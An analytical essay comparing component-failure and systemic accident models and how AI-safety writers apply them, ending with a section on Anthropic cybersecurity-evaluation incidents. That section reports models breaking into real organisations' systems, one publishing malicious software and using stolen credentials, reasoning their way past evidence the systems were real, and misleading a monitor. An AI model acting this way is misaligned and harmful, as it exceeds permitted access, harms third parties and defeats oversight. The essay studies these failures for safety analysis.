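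In *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, Underwood and Waterson (2013) tried to settle the disagreement by studying a real accident. In 2007, an express train derailed near Grayrigg in north-west England, killing one passenger. It had run over a faulty set of points, the movable rails that direct trains from one track to another. The bars that held these rails in position had failed one after another. Five days earlier, a local track manager had volunteered to do a routine inspection but forgot to check these points, and the maintenance records wrongly showed the check as complete. Restricted access to the track, short winter days and a shortage of staff had led the manager to combine two inspections. Network Rail, the company that ran the tracks, also did not fully understand what maintenance the points needed.

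Underwood analysed the derailment with STAMP and with a version of the Swiss cheese model that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau had used since 2002. Waterson drew an AcciMap. All three analyses covered causes from the loose bolts up to the company's approach to maintenance. After Underwood added a sixth level to the Swiss cheese chart, that analysis also covered the regulator. STAMP gave a fuller account of the system's structure and of the feedback that managers lacked. It also took about twice as long and needed several documents to present its findings, while the other methods each needed one chart. Underwood and Waterson concluded that the Swiss cheese model remains viable and that systemic methods are an evolution of it.

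## How AI-safety writers use the contrast

Hendrycks separates the two families of models more sharply than Underwood and Waterson did. He accepts that Swiss cheese, bow ties and fault trees are useful for some systems, but writes that safety engineers largely consider them too simple and out of date. He cites no source for this claim, and it is hard to reconcile with Leveson's remark that such models are almost universal in engineering.

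He argues that AI systems and the organisations around them form complex sociotechnical systems, where accidents can happen without a failure, causes can loop back on themselves, and background conditions can matter more than any single event. Component-failure models handle these features badly, so he thinks people who want safer AI should pay more attention to systemic factors. Because many small changes can add up to a catastrophe, they should also consider broad interventions alongside, or even ahead of, measures against one particular danger.

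### Three reasons and a spilled drink

Hendrycks's main example of an accident without failure is Mars Polar Lander, in which, he says, every component did what its designers intended. The JPL report shows that this claim is too strong. His better example is a normally diligent operator who pays less attention after coming to believe that a machine has taken over part of the job. Testing the operator and the machine separately would not reveal this problem. But the example is a reason to study how parts interact, which engineers can often do without changing a company's culture or a country's laws. For example, a single added line of code fixed the lander's fault.

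Hendrycks shows that causes can be circular with the example of an AI system that ranks advertisements by how many clicks they get. People click more on whatever is at the top. If the system underestimates this effect, it can keep a poor advertisement in first place, where the clicks seem to confirm the ranking. If it overestimates the effect, it may keep shuffling the list. A chain of events describes this badly, and fault-tree analysts would have to cut the loop. Yet the repair could again be narrow, since engineers could show some advertisements in random order, measure how much position matters and correct for it.

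Most of the case for broad interventions therefore rests on indirect causality, which Hendrycks illustrates with an event planner who wants fewer spilled drinks at a crowded party. Asking the guests who spilled drinks last time to be more careful will probably achieve little. A bigger venue or a shorter guest list would reduce the crowding that makes everyone more likely to bump into someone.

This is a good illustration of a systemic factor, but it compares two sensible broad measures with a weak narrow one. The planner could also put lids on the cups, which would help however crowded the venue was and would probably cost less than a bigger venue. If most of the spills happened at one wobbly table, the planner should fix that table.

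Whether a broad measure is better depends heavily on how concentrated the risk is. Suppose ten hazards together have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year. A narrow measure would eliminate 90% of the risk from the largest hazard, and a broad measure at the same price would eliminate 20% of the risk from all ten. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Ten equal hazards | One hazard with 80% of the risk |
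|---|---|---|
| Total risk per year | 1% | 1% |
| Reduction from the narrow measure | 0.09 percentage points | 0.72 percentage points |
| Reduction from the broad measure | 0.20 percentage points | 0.20 percentage points |

With these figures, the narrow measure is more effective if the largest hazard accounts for more than about 22% of the total. The party example works because crowding affects every guest about equally. Hendrycks doesn't show that the risks from AI are spread out in the same way.

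### From competition to catastrophe

The systemic factors on Hendrycks's list are regulation, social pressure, excessive faith in technical fixes, competition, the cost of safety measures, and safety culture. Several of them reinforce one another. For example, research into how AI models reach their decisions takes staff and computing power that a company could have used to build a more capable product. If a rival skips that research and moves faster, the company may feel it has to do the same.

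He then extends the argument to existential risks, which are threats of human extinction or irreversible collapse. In one scenario, competition leads an AI company to spend less on information security. A powerful AI leaks, and someone uses it to release a deadly pathogen. Competition makes the resulting pandemic more likely, though it doesn't cause it directly.

This scenario is itself a chain of events, and good security at the company would break the chain however fierce the competition was. Hendrycks could reply that competition makes good security unlikely and also opens up other routes to disaster. That seems right to some extent. But he doesn't estimate how much competition adds to the risk on each route or how much anyone can do about it, and one would need at least a rough idea of both to conclude that reducing competition is the better investment.

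Hendrycks's evidence consists mostly of analogies. Greenhouse gases make hurricanes more frequent, though nobody can blame a given storm on a given emission, and a poor diet makes people ill, though no single meal does. These analogies show that diffuse causes can matter, but not how much of the risk from AI is diffuse. Hendrycks also doesn't cite any study that compares how well the two families of models help find or prevent accidents. He warns readers not to anchor on the safety approaches used for rockets and power plants, although his main example of an accident without component failure involves a spacecraft and some of the organisational theory he recommends comes from nuclear plants.

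He concludes that AI safety will probably need broad interventions as well as narrow ones, which follows from his argument. His stronger suggestion, that broad interventions may be more effective, is a reasonable hypothesis that he hasn't tested.

### Swiss cheese for AI

Hendrycks also uses the Swiss cheese model. He suggests that each new layer of defence can often be expected to remove about 90% of the remaining risk. The three layers he gives for AI are training a model to refuse harmful requests, giving it an "artificial conscience" that steers it away from actions that are bad for people, and running "watchdogs" that monitor for misbehaviour once it is in use. If each layer stopped 90% of the dangerous cases that reached it, one in a thousand would get through all three.

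This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. If a shared weakness let 1% of cases past every layer, about eleven cases in a thousand would get through instead of one. The layers also address partly different dangers. A model that refuses harmful requests could still do damage while carrying out a harmless one, and the first layer would do little to prevent that.

It is reasonable to use a simple model to plan defences, but Hendrycks's Swiss cheese diagram labels one slice "safety culture", which is also one of his systemic factors. It is therefore not clear why the Swiss cheese model belongs with the outdated models that supposedly ignore such factors.

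### The same theory, with different conclusions

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, turns seven of Leveson's principles into lessons for AI, mostly using systems that were already causing harm as examples. One is software that predicts where crimes will happen. Researchers can adjust it to remove bias, but no change to the software alone will be enough if the police still patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, because they will make more arrests there and those arrests can become training data for the next version.

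Another case is the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk-classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Dobbe analyses it as a control problem, in which the system's process model did not include how a false accusation affects a family and no constraint prevented false accusations. He acknowledges that Leveson's methods will be hard to apply to something as flexible as AI, but thinks they could at least help people decide when not to use AI.

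Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, makes a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report, a review of general-purpose AI by 96 experts. In his view, the experts confuse safety with the reliability of a model's outputs. Accurate facial recognition can be dangerous if someone uses it to persecute a minority. An inaccurate weather forecast may do no harm in aviation, because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

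Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, since safety depends on the setting and a general-purpose model has no fixed setting. This goes too far, because engineers learn a lot by testing valves before installing them, even though, as Leveson points out, a valve's safety also depends on its setting. It is more defensible to say that nobody can declare such a model safe for every use in advance and, as Dobbe also argues, that a simpler system would often be better for critical work.

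In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) compare AI development with past disasters and find the same bad habits, including constant rush and a reluctance to hear bad news. At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, an internal test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The risk department responded by changing the model's assumptions, and about two and a half years later the bank collapsed after selling bonds at a loss.

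These writers reject questions about risk that treat AI as a disaster in itself or focus on hypothetical future inventions, especially when such questions distract from how real systems cause harm. They also treat alignment, the effort to make AI models' goals and behaviour match what people intend, as improving a component. They don't dismiss such technical work, but want people to judge it by what it contributes to the safety of the whole system.

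Leveson's theory doesn't support Kroll and colleagues' rejection of existential risk. The first step of an STPA is for people to agree on the losses they want to avoid, and they can choose one that has never happened. The engineers who drew the Minuteman fault trees were also worried about something that had never happened. Whether AI could cause human extinction is a separate question about the capabilities and tendencies of future systems. Kroll and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Hendrycks and others as an example of the belief that AI safety has to start from scratch, although Hendrycks's textbook relies on many of the same theorists as they do.

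Their description of alignment is also questionable under Leveson's theory. An AI agent that writes code or operates other software is a controller, and in Dobbe's summary of the theory, the first thing a controller needs is the right goal. If the goal is wrong, better feedback could make the agent more dangerous. Alignment work therefore belongs in a systemic analysis, alongside work on permissions, monitoring and management.

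A further reply is that a capable model pursuing its own ends would be a concentrated hazard, like the dominant one in the table above. It could cause harm by many routes and, unlike a worn valve, could look for the weakest safeguard. Work on that one component might then reduce the risk more than improving safety culture in general. But a model can only start from the access people give it, and a careful organisation would give it less. So even someone mainly worried about misaligned models has reason to care about how AI companies run themselves.

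### Systemic methods at an AI company

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used systemic methods to study loss of control at an imagined, typical leading AI developer whose staff use an AI agent to write code for the company's own systems. They reconstructed the developer's controls from public documents, and defined loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They note that Mylius (2025) had earlier used STPA to study how AI companies might lose intellectual property.

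An analysis of the companies' published safety frameworks, using a relative of STPA meant for early designs, found that four important tasks had no named owner, including reporting incidents, assessing catastrophic risks and deciding when to pause or restrict a model. The documents named someone who could expand a model's use but nobody who could reduce it. The companies may well have assigned these tasks internally, but an outsider cannot check.

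One concern in the STPA was timing. A safety team might correctly order the company to stop an agent, but only after the agent had done the damage, because a warning came late or approval was slow. A company that checked only whether it had a shutdown procedure would miss this problem.

Carlucci and colleagues used Hollnagel's FRAM, which looks at ordinary variation in work, to study slower changes. They modelled how developers, the agent, code reviewers and monitoring staff depend on one another, and found that the same company policies shape the work of all four. Over months, exceptions to the rules accumulate, someone removes alerts that never seem to catch anything, and reviewers get more code but no more time. Each change is sensible on its own, but productivity pressure moves them all in the same direction, so safeguards meant to back each other up weaken together, as in Rasmussen's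 account of migration. The safeguards can also weaken suddenly if staff start using a new model while the monitoring is still calibrated for the old one.

These hazards are plausible but have not been observed. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they could model only how companies say they work. They did not estimate how likely or severe the hazards were. They expect that other analysts would draw different diagrams, as the studies of AcciMap and CAST would suggest. They also used language models to propose some of the scenarios, which may have affected what they considered.

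The findings show that systemic methods can reveal problems that testing only the model would miss. They are weaker evidence against the older methods, because Carlucci and colleagues ruled out fault trees, bow ties, FMEA and HAZOP on methodological grounds without trying them. A fault tree can easily include a shutdown order that arrives too late. It could also include the drift as a shared cause, but only if the analyst already suspected it.

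FRAM also assumes that people and machines work as well as they can under imperfect conditions, a limitation that matters more for AI than for chemical plants. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an agent deliberately adapting its behaviour to avoid monitoring would violate this assumption. Their FRAM analysis therefore reveals little about the concentrated hazard that worries many alignment researchers most.

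### One set of incidents, read both ways

A set of incidents at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, illustrates how the component-failure and systemic views direct attention. The incidents cannot show which view is better. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic itself, though METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate.

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests the model's hacking skills in exercises where it has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. In exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular, the instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and several models broke into real organisations' systems. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen real systems installed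 it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) gave a mostly systemic explanation. The two companies had misunderstood each other about internet access. Nobody had checked every connection beforehand or watched the tests as they ran, and the instructions did not say which systems were off limits. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models arguably had good reason to think everything was simulated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) added that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence and that its monitoring work had missed tests run by outside firms.

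By September, Anthropic had changed its view of the models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published by the company, covers a fourth incident and identifies two faults in the models themselves. The models interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and they were willing to risk harm to complete a task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic regretted relying so much on the models' stated beliefs.

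The choice of model clearly mattered. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The exact rates mean little, because the test was designed to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly identified it as a simulation, but the gap is large. The open internet connection can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic acknowledges that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online even though the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

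A fault tree for the four incidents would use an AND gate to join an open internet connection and a model willing to attack real systems. Anthropic believes that isolating the tests properly would have prevented all four incidents, so that was the obvious first repair. But isolating the tests would not make the model safer in a setting where it needs the internet.

The incidents also show why the failure rates of Hendrycks's 90% layers may not multiply. When Anthropic tried one of its automated monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about 50% when Mythos 5's written reasoning was removed. The model's repeated statements that everything was simulated had misled the monitor, so the same bad reasoning defeated two layers at once.

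The investigation can also go beyond the model to the people who decided how to train it. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible and one without. Staff found the version without the exercises much more usable, and the company released that one. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with a wider range of such exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released version.
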